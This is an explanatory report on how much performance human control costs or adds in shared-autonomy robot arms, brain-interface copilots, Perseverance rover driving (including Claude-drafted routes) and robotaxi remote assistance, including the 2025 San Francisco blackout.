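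Reddy and colleagues had 12 people play a video game in which they landed a spacecraft between two flags. Only the person could see the flags. Every participant landed more often and crashed less often with the copilot than without it. The researchers also ran the copilot alone, so theirs is one of the few studies that provide evidence on the cost of control. People with the copilot landed at the right place more often than the copilot did alone, but they also crashed more often.

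In a version with simulated pilots, the copilot flying alone landed at the flags in 2.6 percent of runs and crashed in 15.6 percent. With a simulated pilot that was slow to change its actions, it landed in 28.7 percent and crashed in 18.6 percent. If a landing earns one point and a crash loses *p* points, adding the slow pilot changes the average score by 0.261 − 0.030*p*. The pilot therefore improves the score unless a crash loses about nine points or more.

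In a second test, four people flew a real drone, which had to land on a pad with its camera facing an object known only to the person flying. The copilot took over only when the person wasn't pressing any controls, so people turned the camera and then let go. Again, people flying with the copilot succeeded more often than the copilot alone, but they also crashed more often. In both tasks, though, the researchers had withheld the goal from the copilot, so it had little chance of succeeding alone. The results show the value of knowing the goal, which a person could also give the copilot in a single instruction at the start.

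### The brain-interface copilot

A brain–computer interface turns recorded brain activity into commands. In *Blending of brain-machine interface and vision-guided autonomous robotics improves neuroprosthetic arm performance* (2016), Downey, Weiss and colleagues found that a robot with its own vision could improve grasping under such an interface. In 2025, Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) published a study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that used a wearable cap instead of surgery. The cap records electrical activity through the scalp, where the signal is much less reliable than from implanted electrodes.

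UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes a system in which one program translated brain signals into movements of a cursor or robot arm, while an AI copilot inferred the target and helped the person reach it. Four people took part, three without motor impairments and one man paralyzed from the waist down. They moved a cursor to eight targets, holding it on each for at least half a second, and used the arm to move four blocks to marked positions.

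With the copilot, the hit rate on the cursor targets rose 2.1-fold for participants without paralysis and 3.9-fold for the paralyzed man, according to the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He could not complete the arm task without the copilot. With it, he had a success rate of 93 percent and took about six and a half minutes to move the four blocks.

These large gains come from a very small study. In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), the bioengineer Eduardo Fernández noted that the study had only one patient and no control group, and that the tasks did not simulate daily life. The 3.9-fold gain is also relative to the man working without the copilot, so it does not show whether his continuous steering improved on what the copilot could do alone. A copilot given his choice among the eight targets could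 in principle do all the steering.

*NI-ACT* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed the steering altogether. It read a brief stretch of recorded activity from the motor areas of monkeys' brains once and passed it to a learned program that controlled a simulated arm from camera images. The arm completed 81 percent of grasps in 132 new scenes. The figure fell to 69 percent when the program received only a label for the monkey's intended direction instead of the full pattern of activity. Using a different brain signal in the same scene sent the arm to a different object, so the signal determined the target.

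This design is closer to supervisory control than to shared autonomy. It spares the user from correcting every movement, but it makes a misread signal more serious. Under continuous control, the next signal can correct a bad one. Li and colleagues gave their arm no way to receive a revised goal, so it moves smoothly toward a wrong target until the episode ends. No animal or person controlled the arm live, so the experiment could not show how often a user would want to change the target.

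### Comparisons that include the machine alone

Most studies of shared autonomy aim to help someone use a robot, so they compare assisted people with unassisted people. That comparison cannot measure how much performance is lost by keeping a person in control. Two studies from June 2026 also tested the machine alone. Both used π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

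*SAPS* (Zhou, Yang et al., 2026) tested 14 able-bodied people on a simulated arm and 13 of them on a real one. With the real arm, they stacked cups and took a pen out of a cup while watching through a webcam. Commands took only about 15 milliseconds to reach the real arm, so delay explains little of the failure under direct control. *Assistron* (Song, Fu et al., 2026) asked 17 novices to tidy a table by opening a drawer and putting away four objects within seven minutes. When the arm was about to grasp or release something, the system handed that delicate step to the person.

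| Success rate | Machine alone | Person alone | Shared control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, real arm | 8% | 35% | 64–77% |
| Zhou and colleagues, simulated arm | 8% | 44% | 44–75% |
| Song and colleagues, share of table tasks done | 14% | 96% | 91% |
| Zhou and colleagues, simulated kitchen, expert operators | 91% | 47% | 95% |

In each row, adding a person raised the machine's success rate, so human control improved performance by that measure. The gain reached 69 points where the machine alone succeeded 8 percent of the time, but was less than 4 points where it succeeded 91 percent of the time. An older, smaller robot program, tested on the same kitchen tasks one at a time, fell in between, with 45 percent success alone and 93 percent with a person's help. The tasks and time limits differed, but the pattern fits Branwen's expectation that people contribute less as machines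 improve. None of these machines has reached the stage Branwen describes in chess, where adding a person made the result worse.

The kitchen result is the closest test of that stage, but it is weak evidence either way. The machine alone finished 19 of 30 five-step sequences and the shared system finished 23, a difference that chance could easily produce. The operators gave commands during only 14 percent of the steps, and shared control took slightly fewer steps, so their help did not slow the robot down. The person alone scored low partly because the time limit was short. With three times as long, operators succeeded at 87 percent of the tasks.

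The machine's low scores elsewhere depend on how familiar the task is. When Zhou and colleagues moved a package of cream cheese at least 15 centimeters from the position the robot had learned, the robot succeeded in 23 percent of trials alone and about 94 percent with a person's help. A person has far less to add when developers train a program on the exact task. In *Teleopit* (2026), an operator steering a humanoid robot put a bottle in a box in 96 of 100 attempts. Two programs trained on recordings of those successes then did it alone in 18 and 19 of 20 attempts. The study did not test shared control, but even perfect help could have prevented only one or two failures per program.

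*Stiffness Copilot* (2026) describes earlier work by Rouxel and colleagues in which a person operates a humanoid robot while a learned program determines where the robot should make contact with its surroundings and keeps it stable.

How the system combines the two commands also matters. In Zhou and colleagues' simulation, an equal blend did no better than direct control, probably because one task required the person to move against the machine, and two equal and opposite commands cancel out. A rule that set *a* by how closely the two commands agreed did much better. It set *a* to 1/(1 + e^(−6c)), where *c* is the cosine of the angle between the commands. This is nearly 1 when they point the same way, 0.5 when they are at right angles, and nearly 0 when they are opposed, so a person who steers against the machine regains control immediately. On the real arm, the most successful method was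 simpler. Any push on the joystick gave the person full control of the arm's movement until they let go, which is switching between two controllers rather than shared autonomy in the strict sense.

Averaging can also turn two good plans into a bad one. If the machine would pass an obstacle on the left and the person on the right, the average may run into it. In *AssistDLO* (2026), a study of handling flexible objects such as ropes and cables, people succeeded in 73 percent of trials with simple blending and 76 percent without assistance, although assistance saved time. Song and colleagues avoid averaging by feeding the joystick command into the process that generates the robot's movement, so the movement stays close to what the robot has learned to do. On a drawer task, this produced shorter paths than blending or direct control.

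Assistance can also reduce performance. In Song and colleagues' main experiment, shared control took 325 seconds on average, compared with 306 for the joystick alone, and people completed slightly fewer tasks with it. The robot moved cautiously between objects and sometimes did the wrong thing, so people had to override it. However, they had to give commands for only about 183 of the 325 seconds. Someone who tires quickly might accept slightly worse performance for less work, but measuring only speed and success would make the assistance look useless.

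### Performance and felt control

People do not always choose the form of control that gives them the best results. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) studied the sense of agency, the feeling that one's own actions are producing what happens. They had 24 people guide an arm toward objects under different values of *a*, without telling them the values. Higher values improved performance, measured by the length of the arm's path, but weakened the sense of agency. It weakened even though, at every setting, the arm moved only while the person pushed the joystick and stopped when they let go.

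Earlier studies found similar preferences. Collier and colleagues describe a three-week trial in which people with spinal cord injuries used either manual control or full autonomy. Autonomy took much less effort, but average satisfaction at the end was higher with manual control. In another study, people who could adjust the assistance themselves chose settings that performed worse than the best one, even after they had tried the best one.

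The preference is common but not universal. None of the 13 people who used Zhou and colleagues' real arm ranked direct control first. However, a man with quadriplegia, whom the researchers tested separately at home, ranked it first both in simulation and on the real arm. Shared control had cut his task times by about 16 percent in each setting, with equal or better success. On the real arm, he rated the workload of direct control at 27.5 out of 100, against 37 to 44 for the shared methods. Zhou and colleagues suggest his long experience with robot arms explains this. But in simulation he preferred direct control even to two shared methods he rated as less work.

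Participants in Song and colleagues' study found shared control easier than the joystick and were more willing to use it again, but they trusted it less and agreed less that the robot did what they wanted. If designers ignore these reactions, users who can switch the assistance off may do so and lose the performance it gained.

When a robot heavily corrects a person's commands, the person's feeling of control doesn't settle whether they are still in control. Collier and colleagues propose tracking the angle between the person's command and the robot's movement as a running estimate of part of the sense of agency. In the example of the two glasses, that angle is about 15 degrees when the inference is right and 43 when it is wrong. But a person with a severe tremor may need large corrections to get the glass they want, so a large angle does not prove a loss of control.

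Two more informative tests are whether a different intention would have produced a different outcome and whether the person can still change the outcome when the machine is wrong. In *NI-ACT*, the brain signal determined which object the arm grasped, but the user could not take back a misread choice. In the example with *a* at 0.8, the person pushes the joystick the whole time but cannot keep the arm from drifting toward the wrong glass until the software revises its guess. The operators in the simulated kitchen gave commands during only a seventh of the steps, yet they had more control, because the arm yielded when they pushed against it.

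## Mars rovers

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) operates Perseverance, a car-sized rover that landed in Jezero Crater on Mars in February 2021 to collect rock samples. Mars is on average 225 million kilometers away, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), so a radio signal takes about 12.5 minutes each way. An operator using move-and-wait, as people did on Earth with robot arms controlled over a delay, would fit about nine moves into a four-hour drive. JPL instead sends a day's instructions at once, and the rover carries them out alone. The rover is fully autonomous in the strict sense during a drive, because nobody could intervene in time, but people exercise supervisory control over the mission as a whole.

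### The daily command cycle

*Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign*, by Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, describes how the JPL team plans a drive. When the rover stops for the day, it photographs its surroundings and sends the pictures to Earth with its position and any fault reports. An analyst checks that all the wheels are on the ground and that no hazard is close, then gives a "go" or "no-go" for more driving. Specialists called rover planners use the pictures to build a 3D model of the nearby ground, then draw a route and simulate it. The team sends the commands to the rover through NASA's deep-space antennas, and the rover drives.

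The rover cannot drive all day because its motors and cameras have to warm up in the morning, a low sun spoils the camera images, and it generally has to stand still while it communicates. In the 2022 campaign that Rankin and colleagues describe, the team never managed to plan more than four and a quarter hours of driving in a day. Bandwidth is also limited. A 200-meter drive produces over 250 megabytes of images, so the team usually retrieves only about every fifth image pair.

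A Martian day is about 40 minutes longer than an Earth day, so the rover's working hours shift relative to office hours in California. In some periods the pictures arrive too late for that day's planning shift. During those periods, the rover could drive only every other day if the planners insisted on seeing where it had stopped before sending it further. Weekends add to the wait, because the team plans five days a week and a Friday plan has to cover three Martian days.

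### How AutoNav chooses a path

Rover planners can judge the ground well only near the rover, so they typically plan up to the first 30 meters of a drive in detail. Beyond that, they work from orbital images, which don't show the smaller rocks. They place waypoints up to about 120 meters apart and leave the path between them to AutoNav, the rover's self-driving software.

AutoNav takes a pair of images about once a meter and compares them to measure distances. From these it builds a map that stores one height for each patch of ground, which *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (2020) calls a 2.5D height map. The software looks up to 15 meters ahead, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025). It then generates a branching set of possible paths and ranks them by how well they lead toward the goal. As *MLNav*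 (2022) explains, checking a path for collisions takes most of the computing time, so the software checks paths in ranked order only up to a cutoff. It takes the best path it has checked and can miss a better one ranked lower.

The collision check is deliberately conservative. Calculating exactly how six wheels and a jointed suspension would settle on uneven ground takes too long on the rover's slow computer. Otsu, Ghosh and Matheron (2018), in *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems*, therefore calculate only the worst case for the rover's tilt, its suspension angles and the gap under its belly. If the rover needs a gap of 25 centimeters and the calculation puts the true gap between 22 and 30, AutoNav rejects the path, even if the true gap is well over 25.

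Curiosity, which landed in 2012, has to stop after every 50 to 100 centimeters to take pictures and compute its path. Its successor, Perseverance, does nearly all of this while its wheels are turning, and plans each step from the predicted end of the current one. Both rovers have a top speed of about 150 meters an hour, but JPL's *Mobility* puts Curiosity's speed under autonomous driving at 15 to 18 meters an hour and Perseverance's at about 110.

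AutoNav recognizes the shape of the ground but not what it is made of. According to NASA, it does not detect hazards such as sand. People look for sand in the images and mark "keep-out zones" that the rover is not allowed to enter.

### The Rapid Traverse Campaign

In March 2022 the mission's scientists wanted to move Perseverance to an ancient river delta on the far side of a field of sand ripples. Over the next 31 Martian days the rover covered 5,063 meters in 24 drives, more than in its first 13 months on Mars. AutoNav planned 94.8 percent of the distance.

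Human planners chose a route that suited the software. The delta was 2.4 kilometers away in a straight line, but the direct route crossed ripples and rocky outcrops, where they expected the rover to drive less than 50 meters on many days. They sent it 4.8 kilometers around the edge instead. They forecast 22 drives, and it took 24. At 50 meters a day, the direct route would have taken 48 drives.

Over the last three days the rover drove 699.9 meters, which Rankin and colleagues describe as driving without human path input. People still added waypoints, but without knowing where the rover was. On the second day they sent the first day's list again with more waypoints at the end, and the rover continued from its stored place in the list. On the third day they had seen the results of the first drive but not the second.

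The campaign's log allows a rough estimate of how much driving Perseverance lost to human control. The rover stood still on 7 of the 31 days, two of them because data arrived late and a third because of a fault in planning software on Earth. At the campaign's average of 211 meters a drive, it could have driven about 630 meters in those three days, or 11 percent of the distance it might otherwise have covered. The other four days followed a software reset that stopped the rover after 2,369 meters, less than halfway through the journey. It could not drive again until people had restored its lost settings. Like the jamming arm in the opening example, Perseverance got much further with human supervision, despite losing some time to it.

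### Speed and distance per command

In *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission*, Verma, Maimone and colleagues break down Perseverance's driving up to September 2024 by mode. In unguarded driving, the rover follows a path people have drawn and does not check for hazards ahead.

| Driving mode | Total distance | Average speed | Longest distance in one Martian day |
|---|---|---|---|
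| Full hazard avoidance | 22,332 m | 92 m/h | 331 m |
| Stops at hazards but does not steer around them | 180 m | 102 m/h | 36 m |
| Unguarded | 7,275 m | 83 m/h | 78 m |

The last column shows only the distance driven in that mode. On the day of the 331-meter entry, the rover drove 347.7 meters in total, about 17 of them in some other mode.

Hazard avoidance made little difference to speed. The average speed given for unguarded driving may be too low, because it is based on 88 hours of driving, while the paper's breakdown of those hours adds up to about 73. With 73 hours, the average would be about 100 meters an hour. Driving with full hazard avoidance was 11 percent faster than unguarded driving if the 88-hour total is right, and 8 percent slower if the 73-hour total is right.

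The longest distances differ by a factor of more than four, mainly because the rover spent more time moving with AutoNav. Driving 78 meters at 83 meters an hour takes less than an hour, while driving 331 meters at 92 meters an hour takes 3.6 hours. People could plan only as far as they could see, and AutoNav let the rover use the rest of the day. The current one-day record, reported in JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025), also came from longer driving. The rover covered 411.7 meters in about 4 hours and 24 minutes, or 94 meters an hour, which is barely above the average in the table.

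This also helps explain why earlier missions used self-driving so little. At 18 meters an hour, Curiosity covers 72 meters in a four-hour drive, about as far as people could plan by eye. Rankin and colleagues report that Curiosity and the two rovers before it used AutoNav for less than 7 percent of their driving, though damaged wheels and scientific priorities also limited Curiosity's use of it.

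But the fourfold difference is a poor measure of how much distance a rover loses by waiting for people. Planners often draw the first stretch of a drive themselves before switching to AutoNav, so many unguarded stretches are intentionally short. People also take over where the ground is worst. In March 2024 Perseverance reached terrain where AutoNav repeatedly found no safe path, and for two months people planned every drive. Verma and colleagues compare those 35 drives, which averaged 43 meters, with 143 AutoNav drives, which averaged 130. Despite this threefold difference, the rover would have covered less of that ground without people.

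Perseverance drove 75 percent of its distance with full hazard avoidance, according to the breakdown by Verma and colleagues. The often repeated figure of more than 90 percent autonomous driving also includes other driving modes. Most of the difference is unguarded driving, in which the rover mapped the terrain but followed the path people had drawn without using the map.

### The cost of cautious limits

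Some of AutoNav's trouble in 2024 came from limits that people had set years earlier. It had to avoid slopes that would tilt the rover more than 16 degrees and keep 25 centimeters clear under the rover's body. After a review, the team changed these limits to 20 degrees and 20 centimeters. When the rover began to climb the crater rim that August, its first two drives stopped short, and the team raised the tilt limit to 24 degrees after running thousands of simulated drives. AutoNav then no longer failed to find a path, though wheel slip still ended some drives early. The team did not change a separate safeguard that halts the rover if it actually tilts beyond 25 degrees.

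Planners who write a schedule a day ahead also have to allow for tasks running late. In October 2023 the team began using software that lets the rover start a drive as soon as it has finished earlier tasks, which added nearly 800 meters of driving in the first year. The planners' estimates of battery charge remained cautious. The lowest charge the rover reached that year was more than 12 percent above the level they would have tolerated, a difference that Verma and colleagues equate to more than 200 meters of driving. Supervisory control itself causes losses like these, even though nobody delays the rover while it drives.

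Uncertainty about the rover's position was a larger obstacle. Small errors in the position estimate add up as the rover drives, so AutoNav expands the keep-out zones to be safe. On one weekend in the 2022 campaign, the zones around two craters had expanded enough after 470 meters to close the gap between them, and the rover stopped. Specialists on Earth then had to match its pictures to orbital maps, which could take a day or more.

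JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026) describes software that does the matching on board. It takes about two minutes, is accurate to about 25 centimeters, and was first used in regular operations on February 2, 2026. JPL says the rover can now drive "potentially unlimited distances" without contacting Earth. As of February 16, however, the 699.9 meters driven in 2022 was still the record without human review, according to *A Software-Based Approach to Radiation Mitigation for Planetary Missions* (Nash, Verma and colleagues, 2026). In October NASA (2026) announced that Perseverance had driven farther than any other vehicle on another world. collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026) gives the distance as 45.22 kilometers, covered in five and a half years. Opportunity took almost 15 years to set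 the previous record. Perseverance's total reflects better hardware as well as autonomy, and does not show how far the rover went between human reviews.

### Routes drafted by Claude

People placed the waypoints until December 2025. Perseverance then drove 210 meters on December 8 and 246 meters on December 10 along waypoints from Claude, Anthropic's AI model. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, JPL engineers first gave the model data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude studied orbital images and, according to JPL, slope data to find boulder fields, sand ripples and other hazards. It joined ten-meter segments into a path, critiqued and revised its draft, and wrote the commands in the rover's special-purpose language.

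The engineers ran the commands through the simulation they use every day, which checked more than 500,000 variables. They also had ground-level photographs, which Claude had not seen, that showed the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly, and the drivers divided the route more precisely there. JPL announced that the AI created the route without input from human planners, which is true of the draft, but the commands sent to Mars included the drivers' refinement. Humans had approval control over the route, and AutoNav still steered the rover between the waypoints.

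Anthropic, which sells the model, reports the engineers' estimate that this will halve the time needed to plan a route, but it gives no timings. Both drives were of ordinary length for Perseverance, and nobody drove a human-planned route over the same ground for comparison. The drives therefore show that Claude's routes were usable, but not whether they were better than human-planned ones.

Faster planning could let the rover drive farther when pictures arrive late in a shift, though it would not lengthen the rover's driving day. In the 2022 campaign, a shorter planning process let the team fit in more command cycles. Faster planning would also save skilled labor. Verma and colleagues say that training for their team's roles takes 2 to 12 months of half-time work, with rover planners taking the longest.

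### What people kept, and why

By 2026 JPL had automated the choice of path, much of the timing and, in a first trial, the drafting of the route. People still decided where the rover went, what it stopped to study, which areas were off limits, how much tilt and slip to allow, and whether it should drive at all.

They had good reason to keep the scientific choices, because covering distance is only a means to the mission's goals. The 2022 campaign was fast partly because the scientists gave up most of their observations. In JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA’s Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* (2023), the project scientist Ken Farley warns that a feature on the horizon one day may be behind the rover the next. The same article reports that Perseverance crossed a boulder field in six days of driving, probably 12 fewer than Curiosity would have needed, and stopped twice at boulders the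 scientists had picked out.

People also kept an approval step where they could not predict the result of an action. After the rover grinds a patch of rock, the team always inspects the patch before placing instruments within a few centimeters of it, because the rock sometimes shatters. The team saved time elsewhere, with software that checks a possible target in seconds instead of hours, and cut the whole job from three command cycles to two. To do so, they accepted a greater chance of a wasted attempt but kept the old standard for anything that could damage the rover.

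Rivalry had little to do with Perseverance's driving campaign. Rankin and colleagues attribute their campaign to the scientists' eagerness to reach the delta, and mention China's Zhurong rover only for comparison. Zhurong landed three months after Perseverance and did more than 40 percent of its early driving autonomously, but never more than about 15 meters of it in a day. The distance to Mars made close human control slow with or without a rival, and each day spent waiting was lost to research.

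The mission also does not fit the premise that whoever drops control bears little of the added risk. If Perseverance drove into a crater, NASA would lose a rover worth billions of dollars that nobody could repair. In 2009 its rover Spirit drove into a sand trap and never moved again. Nash and colleagues write that on such a mission "the main constraint is risk". Their positioning software first ran on Mars in September 2023, using old images. The team later tested it on new images without the rover using the results, and did not use it to guide regular driving until 2026.

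## Robotaxis that ask people for help

A whole team at JPL looks after one Mars rover, but robotaxi companies cannot afford anything close to that. Goodall (2024) points out in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* that with one remote operator per car, the only saving over a driver in the seat would be lower wages. The companies therefore let the cars drive themselves and share a small remote staff among them. According to *Advice, not control* (Waymo, 2026), Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or about 43 vehicles per agent. The fleet drove over four million miles and provided over 400,000 rides each week.

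### Remote driving and remote advice

A remote driver controls a car directly, steering, braking and accelerating over a network. Drivers in Lim and colleagues' simulator began to do worse when the delay passed about 300 milliseconds. A remote adviser answers a question or suggests a path, and the car's software decides whether and how to act on the advice. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares such advisers to the dispatchers who already help human truck drivers.

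Interiano was writing for Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, in reply to Senator Edward Markey. In February 2026 Markey sent the same questions about remote staff to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All except Tesla replied that their staff do not drive the vehicles. Waymo has built a tool that lets remote staff prompt a stranded car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but says nobody has used it outside training.

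Tesla's staff can change a car's path or nudge it a short distance forward or back. As a last resort, they can drive it, starting from a standstill and going no faster than 10 miles an hour. Tesla says in its letter that this lets them move a badly placed car without waiting for an emergency worker or a Tesla employee to reach it. Even if the operator's view lags by 300 milliseconds, a car at that top speed is only about 1.3 meters ahead of where the operator sees it. Tesla did not tell Markey how long its delay is.

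Motional uses a form of approval control. When its car meets confusing traffic controls at a pickup point, it stops, requests help and sends a proposed plan. A human agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as making two lane changes in a row to get around a blocked area instead of waiting for it to clear. In a case like that, the human's help makes the trip faster. Motional also reports in its letter that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90 percent of remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 percent now, because the software has learned to avoid them. Motional did not disclose the total number of interactions, so the change in share does not show how much less help its cars need.

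### One request, step by step

When something unusual blocks a Waymo car's lane, the software sends a request if a person's view might help, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed alone. Waymo's system assigns the request to an available human agent with the right certification. The software keeps control of the car and continues working on the problem while it waits. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers.

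When an answer arrives, the software checks it against what the sensors show at that moment, then follows, delays or rejects it. In one Waymo example, a human agent suggested a path, and the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road had cleared, the car backed up to make room, the agent proposed that it merge back into the road, and it did. After helping one car, an agent returns to a shared pool and takes the next request from any car.

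The exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average. Waymo reports a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds from its US centers and 250 from those in the Philippines, so round-trip latency accounts for roughly 0.3 to 0.5 seconds of the exchange.

The software can check a remote agent's answer only against what it can perceive and interpret. It can reject a path with a cyclist in it, but it may accept a wrong answer to a question it could not settle itself. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a case in which federal crash investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. The report raises high latency and the agent's possible lack of a US driver's license as potential causes, but offers no evidence for either.

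### How much latency matters for advice

Markey's office collected these one-way figures from the companies:

| | Typical latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centers | 150 ms | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Waymo, centers abroad | 250 ms | – |
| Motional, car to agent | 300 ms | – |
| Motional, agent to car | 80 ms | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | – | – |

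Markey's office treats the spread as a safety risk and cites research finding that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It also acknowledges that no research or federal standard has set a limit for remote advice. Waymo's agents abroad advise the cars and take several seconds to look and answer, so a round trip of about half a second adds little, and the car does not depend on the answer to avoid a collision. The same delay would be a serious handicap if the agents were driving. Latency matters most at the one company whose staff may drive, which gave no figure for it.

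### The missing intervention rate

All seven companies refused to disclose how often people intervene. Waymo called the number a trade secret and argued that it would not be very informative, since the cars resolve most requests themselves. It said that requests per mile have fallen significantly over time.

Without the number of requests per mile, nobody outside the companies can calculate how much human control reduces performance per mile. They would also need to know the time a car loses to each request and the errors that the answers prevent or cause. Waymo's staffing gives only a rough upper limit on the human effort. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, or about 1.8 minutes for each of 400,000 weekly rides, including the time they spend waiting for work. Cars could lose more time than that, because a car can wait while nobody is working on its request.

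Waymo reports that its cars had 90 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse over 127 million miles than human drivers had in the same areas. But the cars could call for human help throughout those miles, so the comparison does not show how safe they would have been without it.

When the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published the findings, it announced that the senator had asked the federal road safety agency to investigate and was preparing a bill. This bill would set standards for latency and for the location and qualifications of remote staff, and would require companies to report on their operations.

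### Fan-out

The number of machines one person can look after is called fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to get it going again:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

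A remotely driven car has almost no neglect time, so its fan-out is close to 1. If, hypothetically, each robotaxi needed 30 seconds of an agent's time once an hour, its neglect time would be 59.5 minutes and its fan-out would be 60 ÷ 0.5 = 120. A fleet of 3,000 cars would then keep 25 agents busy. If each car needed help four times an hour, the fan-out would fall to 30 and the fleet would need 100 agents, more than the 70 Waymo had on duty.

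Olsen and Goodrich warn against trying to maximize neglect time. One way to lengthen neglect time is to slow the robot down, so that it takes longer to reach its next problem. They also note that interaction time rises with the number of robots, because the operator has to remember what each one is doing. Waymo's agents don't follow particular cars, so they avoid that burden, but they have to make sense of an unfamiliar scene with every request.

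People may be able to handle more than one request at a time. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), which studied remote operators helping automated cars past road works, found this feasible within limits, and the operators were more satisfied handling two requests at once than one. The limits depended on how long a car can go without attention and how many missed requests are acceptable.

### When the requests come together

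Fan-out is an average and does not show how long a car waits for an answer. To staff remote centers, Goodall uses the Erlang C formula, which call centers use to estimate the chance that a caller has to wait. It needs the number of agents, *N*, and the load, *A*, which is the average number of agents the requests would keep busy. If *C* is the chance of waiting and *s* the average time an agent spends on a request, then

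average wait = *C* × *s* ÷ (*N* − *A*)

The gap between *N* and *A* is the spare capacity, and the wait grows very quickly as that gap closes. With 70 agents, 3,000 cars and 30 seconds per request, the illustrative figures are:

| Requests per car per hour | Fan-out | Load (agents kept busy) | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 25 | practically none |
| 2.4 | 50 | 60 | 0.4 seconds |
| 2.7 | 44 | 67.5 | 8 seconds |
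| 4 | 30 | 100 | 6.4 minutes |

The formula does not apply to the last row, because the cars need 12,000 answers an hour and the agents can give only 8,400. But waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue eventually levels off. Each car then gets an answer every 21.4 minutes instead of every 15, and spends the extra 6.4 minutes waiting. About 900 of the 3,000 cars would be waiting at any moment. Raising the requests per car from 2.7 to 4 an hour makes the wait nearly fifty times as long.

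A shared pool copes well with ordinary variation. If each agent looked after a fixed group of 43 cars, a car sending one request an hour would find its agent busy more than a third of the time. In the pool of 70, it would almost never have to wait. But pooling helps because the cars need help at different times. Crandall and Cummings (2007) similarly assume that the robots' tasks are independent in their model of one person supervising several robots. Daw and Hampshire (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, instead work out how to staff a remote center for driverless cars when requests arrive in batches.

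Goodall shows that the number of operators needed depends heavily on how many cars need help at once. If every car in the United States drove itself and needed five minutes of help once in 397 hours, a rate taken from Waymo's 2018 tests in California, 19,072 operators working in shifts could support them all. But about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston at any moment. If an emergency made all of them need help at the same time, the operators for the whole country could serve only about one in eight.

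### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across nearly a third of the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a human agent to confirm that they could cross.

Waymo (2026) described the sequence of events to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The first signals failed around noon, and for some hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose far above normal, and agents took longer to answer. Some cars stood at dark intersections while they waited for a reply. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and began to park the cars or send them back to depots.

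By Waymo's own account, then, a surge of requests delayed the cars. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published within days of the outage, had already reported that the backlog in some cases "led to response delays contributing to congestion". It also reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that Saturday.

According to the filing, the cars also wait until an agent has dealt with their request, so "advice" is only a partial description of remote help. The cars still did all their own steering and braking, but they needed an agent's approval to cross, so a backlog of requests left them queuing in the street.

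Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo told the commission at a January hearing that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". The company first claimed that the number of stoppages was confidential, but released it three weeks later. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96 percent of those stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve it.

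That total overstates the number of long stops at dark signals because it includes cars stuck in ordinary congestion. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, the cars would have made more than three-quarters of their crossings without a long stop. But the total doesn't measure how long the stops lasted beyond the two-minute minimum, and the city's records suggest that some were very long.

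*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo stopped an ambulance on its way to a call, delaying its arrival by 40 minutes. Another held up a city transit vehicle for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. Waymo later told city supervisors that the surge had also delayed hotline answers, according to the county transportation authority, SFCTA.

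The city does not blame every incident on slow answers from human agents. A Waymo blocked firefighters at the burning substation around 2:20 p.m., hours before the surge. The SFMTA also says it cannot easily separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the power cut. Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended rides, so the suspension did not clear the streets. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor writing for Stanford CIS, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Someone would have had to free them in the right order, which is difficult for a system that treats each car separately.

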